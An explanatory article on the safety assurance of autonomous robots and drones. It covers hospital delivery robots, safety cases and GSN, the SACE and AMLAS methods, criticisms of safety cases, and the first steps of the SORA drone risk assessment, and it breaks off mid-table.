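# Safety assurance of autonomous robots and drones near people, in hospitals and in infrastructure

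## What has to be shown before a robot works near people

Safety assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence, through argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For autonomous robots and drones, which select their own movements, this means showing that they are safe enough in the place where their owner intends to run them. Engineers developed most of the methods for aircraft, railways and factory machinery, where a trained person usually stayed in control or a barrier kept everyone else out. Autonomous machines now work without either protection in hospitals, mines and nuclear plants, and over city streets. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous system as one that can take decisions free from direct human control. Such a decision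 may be as small as which side of a trolley to pass.

### A delivery robot in a hospital corridor

A hospital delivery robot might be a roughly waist-high wheeled cabinet that carries medicines and linen from a basement pharmacy to the wards. It steers with a laser scanner and cameras and calls the lift over the hospital's network.

Collision is the obvious danger. Hawkins and colleagues consider a robot that fails to detect someone in its path and keeps going, which might bruise or cut an adult and could break a small child's bones. A wet floor increases the danger because the wheels slip under braking. Hospital corridors also contain many obstacles. The Robot Report described an obstacle course for hospital robots with mobile drip stands, cords, towels on the floor, lift thresholds and a moving wheelchair in a narrow corridor.

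The robot can also trap a person against a wall, a bed or a lift door, even at a speed too low to bruise. A badly stowed load can slide off on a ramp and land on a foot. A parked robot can block the way out in a fire. California's hospital building authority, HCAI, reviews this risk itself, and according to its *Robots & Robotics in Hospitals* (2023), hospitals may not park automated vehicles in exit corridors.

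A delivery robot can harm patients it never comes near if it delivers late. Researchers found five previously unknown security flaws in the TUG, a hospital delivery robot made by Aethon, that an attacker could have used to disrupt medication deliveries, according to the OECD's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Hospital Robots Expose Patient Safety and Privacy Risks* (2022). Ordinary malfunctions can also delay deliveries. Proof News reported in *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* that Moxi, a delivery robot in a Seattle-area hospital, often got lost in the corridors and stuck at the lifts.

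A drone flying over a street can fall on a pedestrian or drop its parcel on one. Its propellers can cut someone. It can hit a cable, a window or another aircraft, and its wreckage can land in front of a car. If it carries blood or a defibrillator, arriving late can also cause harm.

### The basic terms

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For example, a robot rolling towards a nurse whom its sensors have missed is a hazard, and the harm would be the nurse's broken ankle. Lawyers sometimes use the word more widely. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), a proposal for new machinery law, defines a hazard as any potential source of injury or damage to health, so a sharp corner on the robot's cabinet would count. Hawkins and colleagues describe each hazard of an autonomous machine as a short scenario that combines what the machine is doing, the state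 of its surroundings and the action its software selects. In one of their examples, a robot on a planned path keeps its speed and direction when an object is in the way. They deliberately leave out whether the software detected the object. A missed detection is only one possible cause, since the robot might detect the object and still carry on.

*Risk* combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) multiply the two in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*. A hospital robot might scuff a shoe every week and, once in many years, knock over a frail patient who breaks a hip. The two products might be equal, but few hospitals would treat these risks alike, so someone still has to judge which risks are acceptable, and that person is often not the one in danger. Hawkins and colleagues observe that the engineers who build a self-driving car accept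 its risks on behalf of passengers and other road users. The engineers who build a hospital robot likewise accept its risks on behalf of patients.

Any such judgement holds only for an *operating context*, meaning the places, conditions, tasks and people for which engineers have assured the robot's autonomous operation. The delivery robot's context might be two adult wards and the route between them, with staff loading and unloading the cabinet by hand. The same machine can need quite different safeguards elsewhere. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that assists people in a retirement home, which would present other hazards in a factory. The description of the context must also be detailed enough. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a description mentioning only "doors" misses the see-through ones that some laser scanners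 cannot detect. However, too much detail creates more combinations than anyone can analyse.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For the delivery robot, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe when carrying medicines on those two wards. Narrower claims support this one, for instance that the robot stops before touching a person who steps out of a doorway. Each narrower claim is supported by evidence, such as a test report or a calculation. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

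*Verification* means checking that a system meets its written requirements. *Validation* means checking that the requirements, and the system built to them, are right for the real use. NASA's engineers ask "Was the end product realized right?" in verification and "Was the right end product realized?" in validation. Suppose the delivery robot's requirements call for it to stop 30 centimetres short of any obstacle taller than 20 centimetres. Engineers verify this by setting out boxes in a test corridor and measuring the gaps, and the robot passes every time. Then a patient falls on the ward and lies with one arm stretched across the floor. The arm is less than 20 centimetres high, so the robot drives over it while still meeting its requirements. The mistake was in the requirement, so testing with more boxes would not have exposed it. NASA runs verification tests under controlled conditions,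 where engineers can trace a failure to its cause, and validation tests under realistic or simulated conditions, to find out whether typical users can rely on the product.

Electropedia's *functional safety* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines the term as the part of overall safety that depends on units responding correctly to their inputs. This includes a circuit that cuts the motors when someone touches the robot's bumper, but not rounded corners, which protect people whether or not anything is working. A robot can also injure someone when every part works as its maker intended, for example if its scanner misses a glass door. The car industry has a separate standard for this problem, under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

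A *runtime monitor* is software or hardware that checks a robot's behaviour or inputs while it operates, and reports a violation or triggers a response. A monitor on the delivery robot might compare the robot's speed with its distance to the nearest person, and slow the robot when that distance shrinks. Some designs also switch to a simple, trusted controller when the monitor detects that the robot is close to an unsafe state. This is called run-time assurance.

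### Why autonomy makes assurance harder

A factory robot arm in a cage needs much less of this. The fence keeps people out, and a switch on the gate cuts the power when someone opens it, so the arm never has to recognise a person. Driverless trains rely on the same idea. McDermid and colleagues give the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic, and say such systems have good safety records. Autonomy is manageable on its own, and the difficulties begin when an autonomous machine shares its space with people who have not agreed to behave in any particular way.

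Nobody can list everything that could happen in such an environment. Hawkins and colleagues point out that an urban street has too many possible scenarios to specify, and that any scenario the engineers fail to identify gets no safeguard. A hospital corridor is smaller but has the same problem. An obstacle course contains only the obstacles its designer chose, so it may not include, for example, a bunch of foil balloons that a visitor leaves at scanner height on a ward. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, consider "unknown unknowns" unavoidable in the real world. They add that the simple protective functions that can contain AI inside a factory are unlikely to adapt easily to more open places.

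One answer is to restrict the robot's environment. Farrell and colleagues find that most deployed autonomous systems already work under tight restrictions, such as a maintenance robot on a fenced solar farm, and they defend many of these limits as sound engineering. A hospital can impose some restrictions, such as reserving a service lift for the robot or keeping it off the children's ward, but clearing people from the public corridors would remove much of the reason for having the robot.

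Learned components raise a different problem. Many robots recognise people with software trained on examples, so there is no complete written rule for what counts as a person, let alone one in terms of camera pixels. Engineers understand the failure modes of conventional hardware and software well enough to know what to test. Troubitsyna and colleagues conclude that no comparable theory exists for learned models, and that this restricts them to functions whose failure people are prepared to accept. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the European Union's new machinery law, lists safety components with self-evolving, machine-learning behaviour as a separate category of machinery. The problem affects some robots more than others. Machine learning is not central in eight of the eleven case studies that Farrell and colleagues compare, and the delivery robot's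 emergency stop could work from a conventional scanner with no learned part.

In older systems, a human operator dealt with whatever the designers had not foreseen. That fallback has become much less dependable. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an autonomous car. A corridor robot is easier to take over than a car, but at walking pace it covers more than 40 metres in that time. People are also poor at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention. They lose practice, and sometimes override a robot that is behaving safely because they misunderstand what it is doing. A remote operator also has trouble getting the right information soon enough.

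The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the control system of an autonomous mobile machine to perform the safety functions by itself. A remote supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. A member of staff walking beside the robot could react faster. The hospital robot Moxi ended up with such a handler, and an intensive-care nurse told Proof News that she could not see the point of a robot that always had a human with it.

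Software also changes after approval. NASA runs a verification programme once for each design, provided the design stays the same, but a delivery robot may receive updates throughout its life. Troubitsyna and colleagues want automated ways to re-evaluate safety cases because manual review is slow and poorly suited to quick releases. Refusing updates can also be unsafe. The TUG's security flaws needed patches, and a hospital that refused them to preserve the approved version would have left its robot open to attack. Even if the software stays the same, a change to the building, such as a new glass door at the ward entrance, could undermine the approval, because operation outside the original assumptions can invalidate earlier verification and validation, as Farrell and colleagues note.

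McDermid and colleagues think the new methods add to established safety engineering rather than overturn it. Engineers must still, for example, look for single points of failure and remove them or limit their effects.

### Stopping, and coming down

When a robot cannot continue normally, it needs a *minimum-risk action*, the response its designers have chosen to reduce danger. For ground robots this is usually to stop. Farrell and colleagues use the term passive safety for a system that remains safe if it performs no actions. The delivery robot comes close to this on a wide, quiet stretch of corridor, because its brakes hold and people can walk round it.

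Stopping can still be the wrong response. Hawkins and colleagues list a robot's options on meeting an object as carrying on, slowing down, changing path, or stopping and waiting, and they mark the last as a possible obstruction hazard. The delivery robot might block a fire door or a resuscitation team. A sudden stop can also surprise whoever is behind. In another of their examples, an autonomous car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who is not there, and the driver behind runs into it.

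A drone in flight has no passively safe state, because it falls if its motors stop. It can hover only while it has battery power, working motors and a usable estimate of its position. Its safety case therefore has to cover where it lands and what happens if people are standing there. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where satellite positioning is unavailable. The engineers concentrated on the drones' ability to retrace their route and land safely after a failure. Over a street, the route back may pass above people. It also helps if the drone responds before conditions exceed what it can handle. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a drone able to fly in winds below 15 kilometres per hour might treat 12 as its limit, which leaves a margin for slow or inaccurate sensing.

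### The kinds of evidence

A safety case needs evidence from several sources because none is enough alone. Tests on the real machine cover only a few of the very many situations it could meet. A mathematical proof covers every situation in a model, but someone must then show that the model is close enough to the robot and its surroundings. Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to use proof only in combination with testing. Risk assessment comes early because it determines what the rest of the evidence has to address. For drones, it often follows the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for deciding what evidence an operation needs.

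| Kind of evidence | Question it answers about the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Argument | Why do the claims and evidence, taken together, justify using the robot on these wards? |
| Risk assessment | What could hurt someone, how badly, and how likely is it? |
| Formal proof | Does the control logic obey a stated rule in every case that the model covers? |
| Simulation | How does the robot behave in many varied situations, including some too rare or dangerous to stage? |
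| Laboratory test | Does the real machine stop within the required distance under controlled conditions? |
| Monitoring in operation | Is the robot within its safe limits at this moment? |
| Field trial | Does it work safely among this hospital's own patients, staff, lifts and doors? |
| Accident record | What has gone wrong with robots already in service, and why? |

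## How a safety case is built and tested

A safety case argues from test reports and proofs to the claim that the robot is safe enough on these two wards, in a form that other people can check. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators began setting safety goals instead of prescribing the means, and operators had to show how they met those goals. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The reasoning was that developers and operators understand a fast-changing technology better than regulators do, and that detailed rules tend to lag behind it. This approach suits robots well, but it also means that the organisation with most to gain from approval usually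 writes the argument.

### The parts of an argument

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the SCSC, a British club of safety engineers, sets out the rules of GSN. GSN gives each kind of part in a safety case its own symbol and joins the symbols with arrows, so that a reader can trace any claim down to its evidence. The table shows one branch of an argument for the delivery robot, with invented figures.

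| GSN element | What it holds | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The robot is acceptably safe when it carries medicines on the two wards. |
| Context | Information that fixes what the claim means | Ward plans, a top speed of 1.2 metres per second, and the hospital's definition of "acceptably safe" |
| Strategy | The reasoning that divides a claim into narrower ones | Take each hazardous scenario in turn. |
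| Narrower goal | A claim that supports the one above | The robot stops before it touches a person who steps out of a doorway. |
| Assumption | A statement that the argument relies on but does not prove | The person comes into view at least 1.5 metres ahead. |
| Solution | A piece of evidence | A detection test report and a braking test report |

The claim about the doorway needs both the detection report and the braking report. Suppose the first shows that the robot reacts within 0.3 seconds, during which it travels 0.36 metres, and the second shows that it then stops within 0.8 metres. The robot therefore stops within 1.16 metres, about a third of a metre short of the person. If a wet floor doubles the braking distance, the total rises to 1.96 metres and the robot hits them. Both reports would still be accurate, but the argument would fail because the engineers tested the brakes on a dry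 floor and nobody recorded that condition in the context.

Assumptions need the same scrutiny. Witulski (2016), in slides on spacecraft electronics, defines an assumption as an "unsubstantiated claim". Neither test report supports the assumption that people always appear at least 1.5 metres ahead.

Engineers can build the diagram downwards from the top claim or upwards from the evidence they already have. Working upwards is convenient, but it can tempt them to claim only what they have already tested. They also reuse argument structures called patterns, which leave blanks for each system's details. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that reuse can be dangerous where a pattern does not fit. For example, a pattern that worked for a warehouse robot might not account for people who cannot move out of the way.

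### The eight stages of SACE

The SACE guidance provides such patterns for autonomous systems and a process for producing the evidence they require. The University of York first issued it in July 2022. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly revises the final stage, which covers verification. Engineers follow the process alongside their ordinary safety work and return to earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem.

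| Stage | What the engineers produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | A description of what the robot does autonomously, a model of its surroundings, a set of operating scenarios, and checks on the model and scenarios |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | An analysis of the robot's decisions and a validated list of hazardous scenarios |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Safety requirements for the whole robot, and any restricted modes of operation |
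| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements for each level of the design, with reasons why they preserve the intent of the level above |
| 5. Design | The design, a log of the main decisions, their justification and an independent review |
| 6. Hazardous failures | An analysis of how the design could fail dangerously, with changes or extra requirements to prevent it |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Assessments of how the robot recognises and crosses its limits, and a tested strategy for reducing risk beyond them |
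| 8. Verification | A strategy, a plan, a log of the work and the results |

The operating context includes the limits of the robot's job. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot that delivers packages but relies on a person to load them. The operating scenarios describe how events unfold, such as a robot and a staff member approaching the same corner from different corridors. Engineers can check the scenarios against records from robots already in service, which may contain encounters that nobody thought of.

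To find hazardous scenarios, engineers break each operating scenario into steps and mark every point where the robot makes a decision. At each point, they consider whether an object is present, whether the robot detects one, and which of four possible responses it makes, which gives sixteen combinations. Some are impossible, since a robot cannot steer round an object it has not detected. Others are easy to overlook, such as when the robot detects an object correctly but only slows down, which still ends in a collision, though a milder one.

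The *safe operating concept* sets out how the whole robot must behave to keep these scenarios from causing harm. Its requirements describe observable behaviour, and the choice of parts comes later. One example in SACE requires a moving robot to sound a warning when a person is present. On a ward at night, this could wake patients along the route. Another, for an insulin pump, forbids alarms that unnecessarily distract intensive-care nurses. A hospital robot would probably need both rules. The concept can also include a restricted mode after a fault. A passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might continue at low speed to a safe place, and the delivery robot might move slowly to the nearest bay if its camera failed.

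Engineers then translate the requirements into demands on individual parts. "Stop before touching anyone" becomes a detection range, a reaction time and a braking distance. Each step can lose some of the original intent, so Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to explain why the detailed requirements still capture it, not just link the two sets of requirements. If a purchased part such as a laser scanner cannot meet its requirement, the engineers may have to add a sensor and redistribute the requirements.

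A second identical scanner would not help detect a glass door, because both would miss it. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask for diversity as well as duplication, for instance through different sensing technologies or separate development teams. They consider diversity particularly hard to achieve in software.

Engineers search for hazardous failures by applying a list of guidewords from HAZOP, an established technique, to each part of a design. With "part of", they might consider a robot that detects a wheelchair but not the patient's extended leg. With "as well as", they might consider one that treats both the corridor and the top of a staircase as floor. Hawkins and colleagues propose extra guidewords for autonomous systems, including "erroneous but credible", which would cover a robot that places itself one doorway further along than it is. After changing the design to remove a failure,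 engineers repeat the analysis because the change may have introduced another.

The verification stage uses tests, simulations and proofs. For tests, the revised pattern calls for evidence that the robot passed, that the tests covered enough of the operating context, and that the people, tools and test platform were good enough for the results to be trusted. For proofs, engineers must show that the property they proved means the same as the requirement, and that their model represents the real robot. An argument with excellent results can still be weak on any of these points. For example, five hundred successful stops in an empty corridor are little evidence that a robot will stop reliably when the corridor is full of visitors.

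### Inside and outside the operating context

SACE's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The pattern divides this into two claims, one about operation inside the operating context and one about operation outside it. To support the first, engineers argue that they have found the hazardous scenarios and dealt with each one. They cannot rely on the same list of scenarios for the second claim, because they drew it up for conditions inside the operating context.

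A robot can leave its operating context without moving if the conditions around it change. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that can work safely in rain but not in snow. When rain turns to sleet and then to snow, the robot has no clear point at which to stop. A burst pipe could also take the delivery robot out of its operating context by flooding a corridor approved only for dry operation.

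Engineers therefore need evidence that the robot detects the limit in time. Often it can only measure something related to the limit. A self-driving car might use its windscreen wipers switching to fast as a stand-in for the maximum permitted rainfall, which is acceptable if they switch before the rain reaches that maximum. The delivery robot might infer from wheel slip that the floor is wet, but this would be too late if the wheels slipped only once the robot braked for a patient. The robot could also switch rapidly in and out of autonomous operation near the limit, so engineers may make it wait before resuming.

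The handover can be dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a ship that steers itself in wide channels and returns control to the crew in narrow ones. It might keep control for too long, or hand over when the crew is not ready. To find such cases, engineers draw a diagram with four states, based on whether the system is inside or outside its context and whether it is operating autonomously. They then examine each transition between states. For example, a system that is outside its context and under human control should never start operating autonomously.

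When a system leaves its operating context, the best response is often to return to it. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can rise, but a car cannot end a storm, so its designers need another way to reduce the danger. The guidance acknowledges that engineers can only analyse the conditions outside this context that they can imagine. For example, a safety case might show that a robot responds well to a flooded corridor but omit smoke because nobody thought of it.

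### What SACE leaves to others

SACE covers work done before the robot enters service. This includes planning for operation and maintenance, but not the safety work done during those phases. A hospital that follows SACE fully still needs a way to detect, for example, that a new floor polish has lengthened the robot's braking distance. Monitors that check the safety argument's conditions during operation can do part of this work.

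The method also treats one autonomous system at a time. It considers how that system interacts with others, but not the extra problems that arise when several systems work together. For example, two delivery robots could each stop correctly for the other outside a lift and together block the corridor, even though each had a sound safety case.

The largest omission in the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues is a definition of "sufficiently safe", which they assume somebody else has supplied. They illustrate the difficulty with a UK Law Commission consultation on self-driving cars, which offered the public three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. For a delivery robot, the natural comparison is a porter pushing a trolley, but a hospital may not know how often its porters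 bump into people. An average can also hide an unfair result, since a robot might hit fewer people than porters do, but mostly patients with walking frames. Judging performance scenario by scenario, an alternative the guidance mentions, would reveal this.

### From a hazard to a learned detector

SACE does not cover the development of individual components. For components trained on examples, York has a companion method, the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Engineers using SACE assign safety requirements to the learned component, and AMLAS produces an argument that the component meets them. That argument rests on the stated assumption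 that the requirements are correct, so any mistake in the analysis of the whole robot carries over into it.

The guidance's recurring example is a car that must recognise pedestrians. The same steps apply to the delivery robot that drove over the fallen patient's outstretched arm.

In the hazardous scenario, a person is lying across the robot's path and the robot keeps its speed and direction. The robot as a whole must stop before touching anyone in its path, whether standing, sitting or lying. Engineers then decide how much of this requirement depends on the learned detector. AMLAS allows less strict requirements for a learned component if a conventional one backs it up. However, a laser scanner that sweeps 20 centimetres above the floor passes over the person's arm, so it cannot serve as a backup in this case.

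The next step is to restate the requirement for software that receives only pixels. In the car example, recognising a pedestrian becomes drawing a box around them that is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them. For the fallen patient, the box must reach the fingertips. AMLAS requires targets for performance and for robustness, which is the detector's ability to keep working when conditions vary. Its examples include detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and detecting a person in any pose.

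A detector could meet the accuracy target and still miss every person on the floor. If 2% of the test images show someone on the floor, a detector that missed all of them and judged every other image correctly would have an accuracy of 0.98, comfortably above the target. The engineers therefore need a separate target for people on the floor, and they should derive it from the risk to the patient before they know what the model can achieve.

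Hawkins and colleagues ask whether the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Relevant images are taken from the height of the robot's camera, because a ceiling camera would show a fallen person from a different angle. Complete data cover the ways conditions vary. In the guidance's road sign example, 43 signs in seven kinds of weather, at seven times of day and with eight degrees of obstruction, give 16,856 combinations. The data for most practical systems cannot cover every combination, so engineers record the gaps and explain why they are tolerable.

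Balance in the data matters because falls are rare in ordinary footage. The guidance cites a model for predicting acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for women too. The data must also be accurate, including the labels people attach to the images. For the car, the guidance suggests marking a pedestrian's position at the part of the body closest to the road. The equivalent rule on the ward would be to mark the outstretched hand.

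Engineers cannot ask frail patients to fall over so that they can be photographed. They might instead photograph staff lying on the floor and add simulated images, but they would have to justify substituting healthy volunteers in uniform for patients in gowns, half covered by blankets.

The data is divided into three sets: one for developing the model, one for the developers' own tests, and one for independent verification. The people who collect the verification set look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They keep their images from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the model to pass a particular image without fixing the general weakness.

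Training usually produces several candidate models, and choosing one involves a trade-off. A more sensitive model detects more fallen people but also makes the robot stop for more laundry bags, and a robot that stops constantly will block the corridor and deliver late. The developers record why they chose their model. If the verification team then discovers that it misses people under dark blankets on dark floors, the developers would have to collect more images and retrain it, or the hospital would have to restrict the robot's route.

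Mathematical proof can help with verification, but its results may be hard to relate to conditions in a hospital. According to the guidance, proving that a classification stays stable when each pixel changes by less than 0.06 does little to show how the model copes with rain. Finally, the engineers install the model and test it with the robot's real camera, computer and brakes, because the robot can still run over the patient's hand if a correct detection arrives half a second late.

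AMLAS mainly addresses supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples and then leave it unchanged. Paterson and colleagues say that teams have applied it in healthcare, cars and aerospace. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) uses AMLAS to argue that a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system is safe. Following the process for this one component produces 34 pieces of evidence.

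### The BIG Argument

The "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded" (BIG) Argument that Habli and colleagues proposed in 2025 places SACE and AMLAS inside a larger structure. Its top level is an ethical argument whose central claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's freedom are fairly distributed among everyone affected. Below that, the argument about the whole system follows SACE, and the argument about models trained for a specific purpose follows AMLAS. A further argument covers general-purpose models, such as a language model that might interpret spoken instructions to the robot. The evidence for this argument comes from capability evaluations, independent audits and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

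The ethical argument addresses part of what SACE leaves open. The delivery robot saves nurses a walk, but patients on the wards bear much of the collision risk. Engineers would have to show that patients benefit too, because the argument pattern does not allow any group to bear only risk. This makes the judgement of "sufficiently safe" visible and open to dispute, but does not settle whether the robot meets that standard. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements.

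They also want safety arguments to reflect how people really work. Their example is a study of intravenous infusions in intensive care, where the official procedure required a written prescription before a nurse gave a drug. In emergencies, doctors sometimes told nurses to go ahead and wrote the prescription later. A robot that released medicine only with an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but could delay an urgent dose. An analysis based on the hospital's rule book would miss this hazard.

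### Nimrod and the case against safety cases

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all fourteen people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that it had been prepared carelessly and had missed serious dangers. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. He recommended making safety cases shorter and renaming them "risk cases" to turn attention back to what could go wrong.

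Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more general objection in 2011. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. Leveson argued that engineers should instead try to show how the system could cause harm. On this view, the Nimrod safety case failed partly because its writers had to argue that the aircraft was safe, and not only because they applied the method badly.

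This objection applies only partly to the York methods. SACE's searches for hazardous scenarios and failures, and AMLAS's hidden test images, are meant to find problems. But every argument pattern begins with a claim that something is sufficient, correct or safe, and leaves engineers to supply the support. A team short of time could fill in the whole pattern without seriously doubting any of its claims. The complaint about paperwork also has some merit, given the 34 pieces of evidence for a single detector.

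Habli and colleagues accept that safety cases can turn into a bureaucratic exercise. They reply that a safety case should be a shared way of thinking about safety, and that the document only records it. This is reasonable advice, but it is hard to test as a defence of safety cases, because supporters can blame any failure on the wrong mindset.

A more concrete remedy is to write the doubts into the argument. A *defeater* is a recorded reason why a claim might be false, or why its evidence or reasoning might be inadequate. In the doorway argument, a nurse might step out half a metre ahead of the robot, which would contradict the assumption about distance. The volunteers in the detection test might have worn bright clothing, which would weaken that report. The engineers might have tested the brakes with an empty cabinet, in which case a loaded robot could still hit someone even if both reports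 were accurate.

The engineers must answer each doubt or make a change in response. They could slow the robot to 0.4 metres per second beside doorways. If braking distance grows with the square of speed, the robot would then stop within about 20 centimetres, and the nurse would be safe. The 2021 version of the GSN standard added symbols for such challenges, and markers for points where the argument needs a separate justification of confidence. SACE places one of these markers on the list of hazardous scenarios, because everything below it in the argument depends on that list being complete.

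In Assurance 2.0, an approach developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, engineers are meant to search actively for doubts about the safety case, called defeaters, until no remaining doubt would change the decision to use the system. This is stricter than collecting favourable evidence until there seems to be enough. The result still depends on who does the searching, because a team that believes its robot is safe may record only the doubts it can answer.

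For this reason, the choice of reviewer matters as much as the notation. SACE (Hawkins et al.) recommends that the reviewers of a high-risk design come from a different organisation, while colleagues who can take an independent view may be enough for a low-risk one. A ward nurse and a porter could usefully challenge the delivery robot's safety case because they know how people come out of doorways, even if they know nothing about GSN.

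### Whether safety cases work

There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, report critics' complaint that robust evidence of their effectiveness as a form of regulation is lacking, and do not dispute it. They add that organisations adopt safety cases on "face validity", meaning that the method looks sensible. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems guidance* says that companies, regulators and government bodies use and recommend SACE and AMLAS. This is York's description of its own methods, and such use and recommendations would not show that the methods prevent accidents.

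Accident statistics cannot easily show whether safety cases improve safety. Industries often adopted them after a disaster, when they were changing many other things as well, so a later fall in accidents could have several causes. An experiment could test the narrower claim that a safety case helps reviewers find faults. Researchers could plant known faults in a robot's design and give the design to two groups of reviewers, one with a safety case and one with only the underlying test reports. If the first group found more of the faults, the safety case would have been worth the effort. If it found fewer but felt more confident, the result would support Leveson's criticism.

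Safety cases also take a lot of work to maintain. A change to one sensor can affect claims in many parts of the argument, and people may trust an outdated case more than they should. Storing the argument in a form that software can search makes the affected claims easier to find, and some tools can regenerate parts of an argument when a proof changes.

Language models could take over more of this work, since they can easily fill in an argument pattern with labelled blanks. But they can also produce plausible, false statements, which Habli and colleagues regard as an open problem for safety-critical uses. Drafting a safety case with a model could therefore reproduce the Nimrod problem much faster. Using a model to suggest defeaters looks less risky than using it to write the case, because a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, whereas a false reassurance in the argument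 could hide a hazard until the robot encounters it on the ward.

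## Risk assessments and rules for robots and drones

Regulators decide how much evidence an owner must produce before a robot or drone may operate, and who checks that evidence. They treat drones and ground robots differently. A European drone operator usually assesses one type of flight over one area, and the result determines how much evidence the authorities require. The maker of a ground robot assesses the product before selling it and relies largely on published standards.

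### SORA, step by step

European law sorts drone flights into three categories. Flights in the "open" category carry little risk and need no prior authorisation, while the rules for the "certified" category are much like those for crewed aircraft. The "specific" category lies between them, and its usual risk assessment method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation authorities, developed SORA. Version 2.5, in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), has ten steps.

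JARUS set two main targets for SORA: fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, and fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per ten million hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace. Ten drones flying eight hours a day would take 34 years to reach a million hours, so an operator cannot check the first target by counting deaths, and SORA uses classes and tables instead.

Suppose a hospital wants to fly medicines across a town to a clinic. The drone measures 1.5 metres between its blade tips and can reach 25 metres per second. It flies beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), so the pilot cannot see it. SORA would not cover the flight if it carried dangerous goods such as hazardous medical samples.

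The operator first maps the space the flight needs. The normal route is surrounded by a margin, called the contingency volume, in which the pilot can still bring a straying drone back. The ground beyond that margin is a buffer where the drone should come down if the pilot loses control. A simple rule makes the buffer as wide as the greatest height the drone might reach, so a drone that might climb to 100 metres needs a buffer of 100 metres on each side.

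The second step gives the flight a ground risk class, based on the drone's size and speed and the population density below. At 1.5 metres, the drone falls in the second-smallest size category, which covers drones of up to 3 metres and 35 metres per second. Over a town of houses and low apartment blocks, with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre, its ground risk class is 6. The class would be 4 over small farms and 7 over a typical city centre.

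The operator must base the class on the most crowded part of the route and its buffer, so a single dense block could raise it. Census maps typically show commercial and industrial areas as unpopulated, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). A shopping street might look empty on such a map and be full at midday.

In the third step, the operator can deduct points, each representing roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. The hospital's drone is too light to break through a roof, so the operator can deduct one point for people who are indoors. The operator can deduct another for a parachute with suitable test evidence, which brings the final class to 4. The operator must then recalculate the buffer, because a drone under a parachute drifts with the wind.

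Steps four to six of SORA deal with other aircraft. SORA has four air risk classes, from ARC-a, where crewed aircraft are very unlikely, to ARC-d, the highest risk. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, the British version, gives flights in ordinary uncontrolled airspace an initial class of ARC-c, even below 500 feet, because aircraft may appear there without warning. Crewed aircraft are more likely near a hospital with a helipad.

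The operator can argue for a lower class. For example, the authority may accept ARC-b if local records show little low-level traffic and the hospital agrees to ground the drone whenever an air ambulance is due. The drone then needs only a basic means of detecting and avoiding other aircraft. It usually avoids them by descending rapidly, which takes it closer to the people below.

The seventh step combines the ground and air classes into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI. At higher levels, the operator must give stronger reasons to believe the flight will stay under control.

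| Air risk class | Final ground risk class 1 or 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Class 6 | Class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
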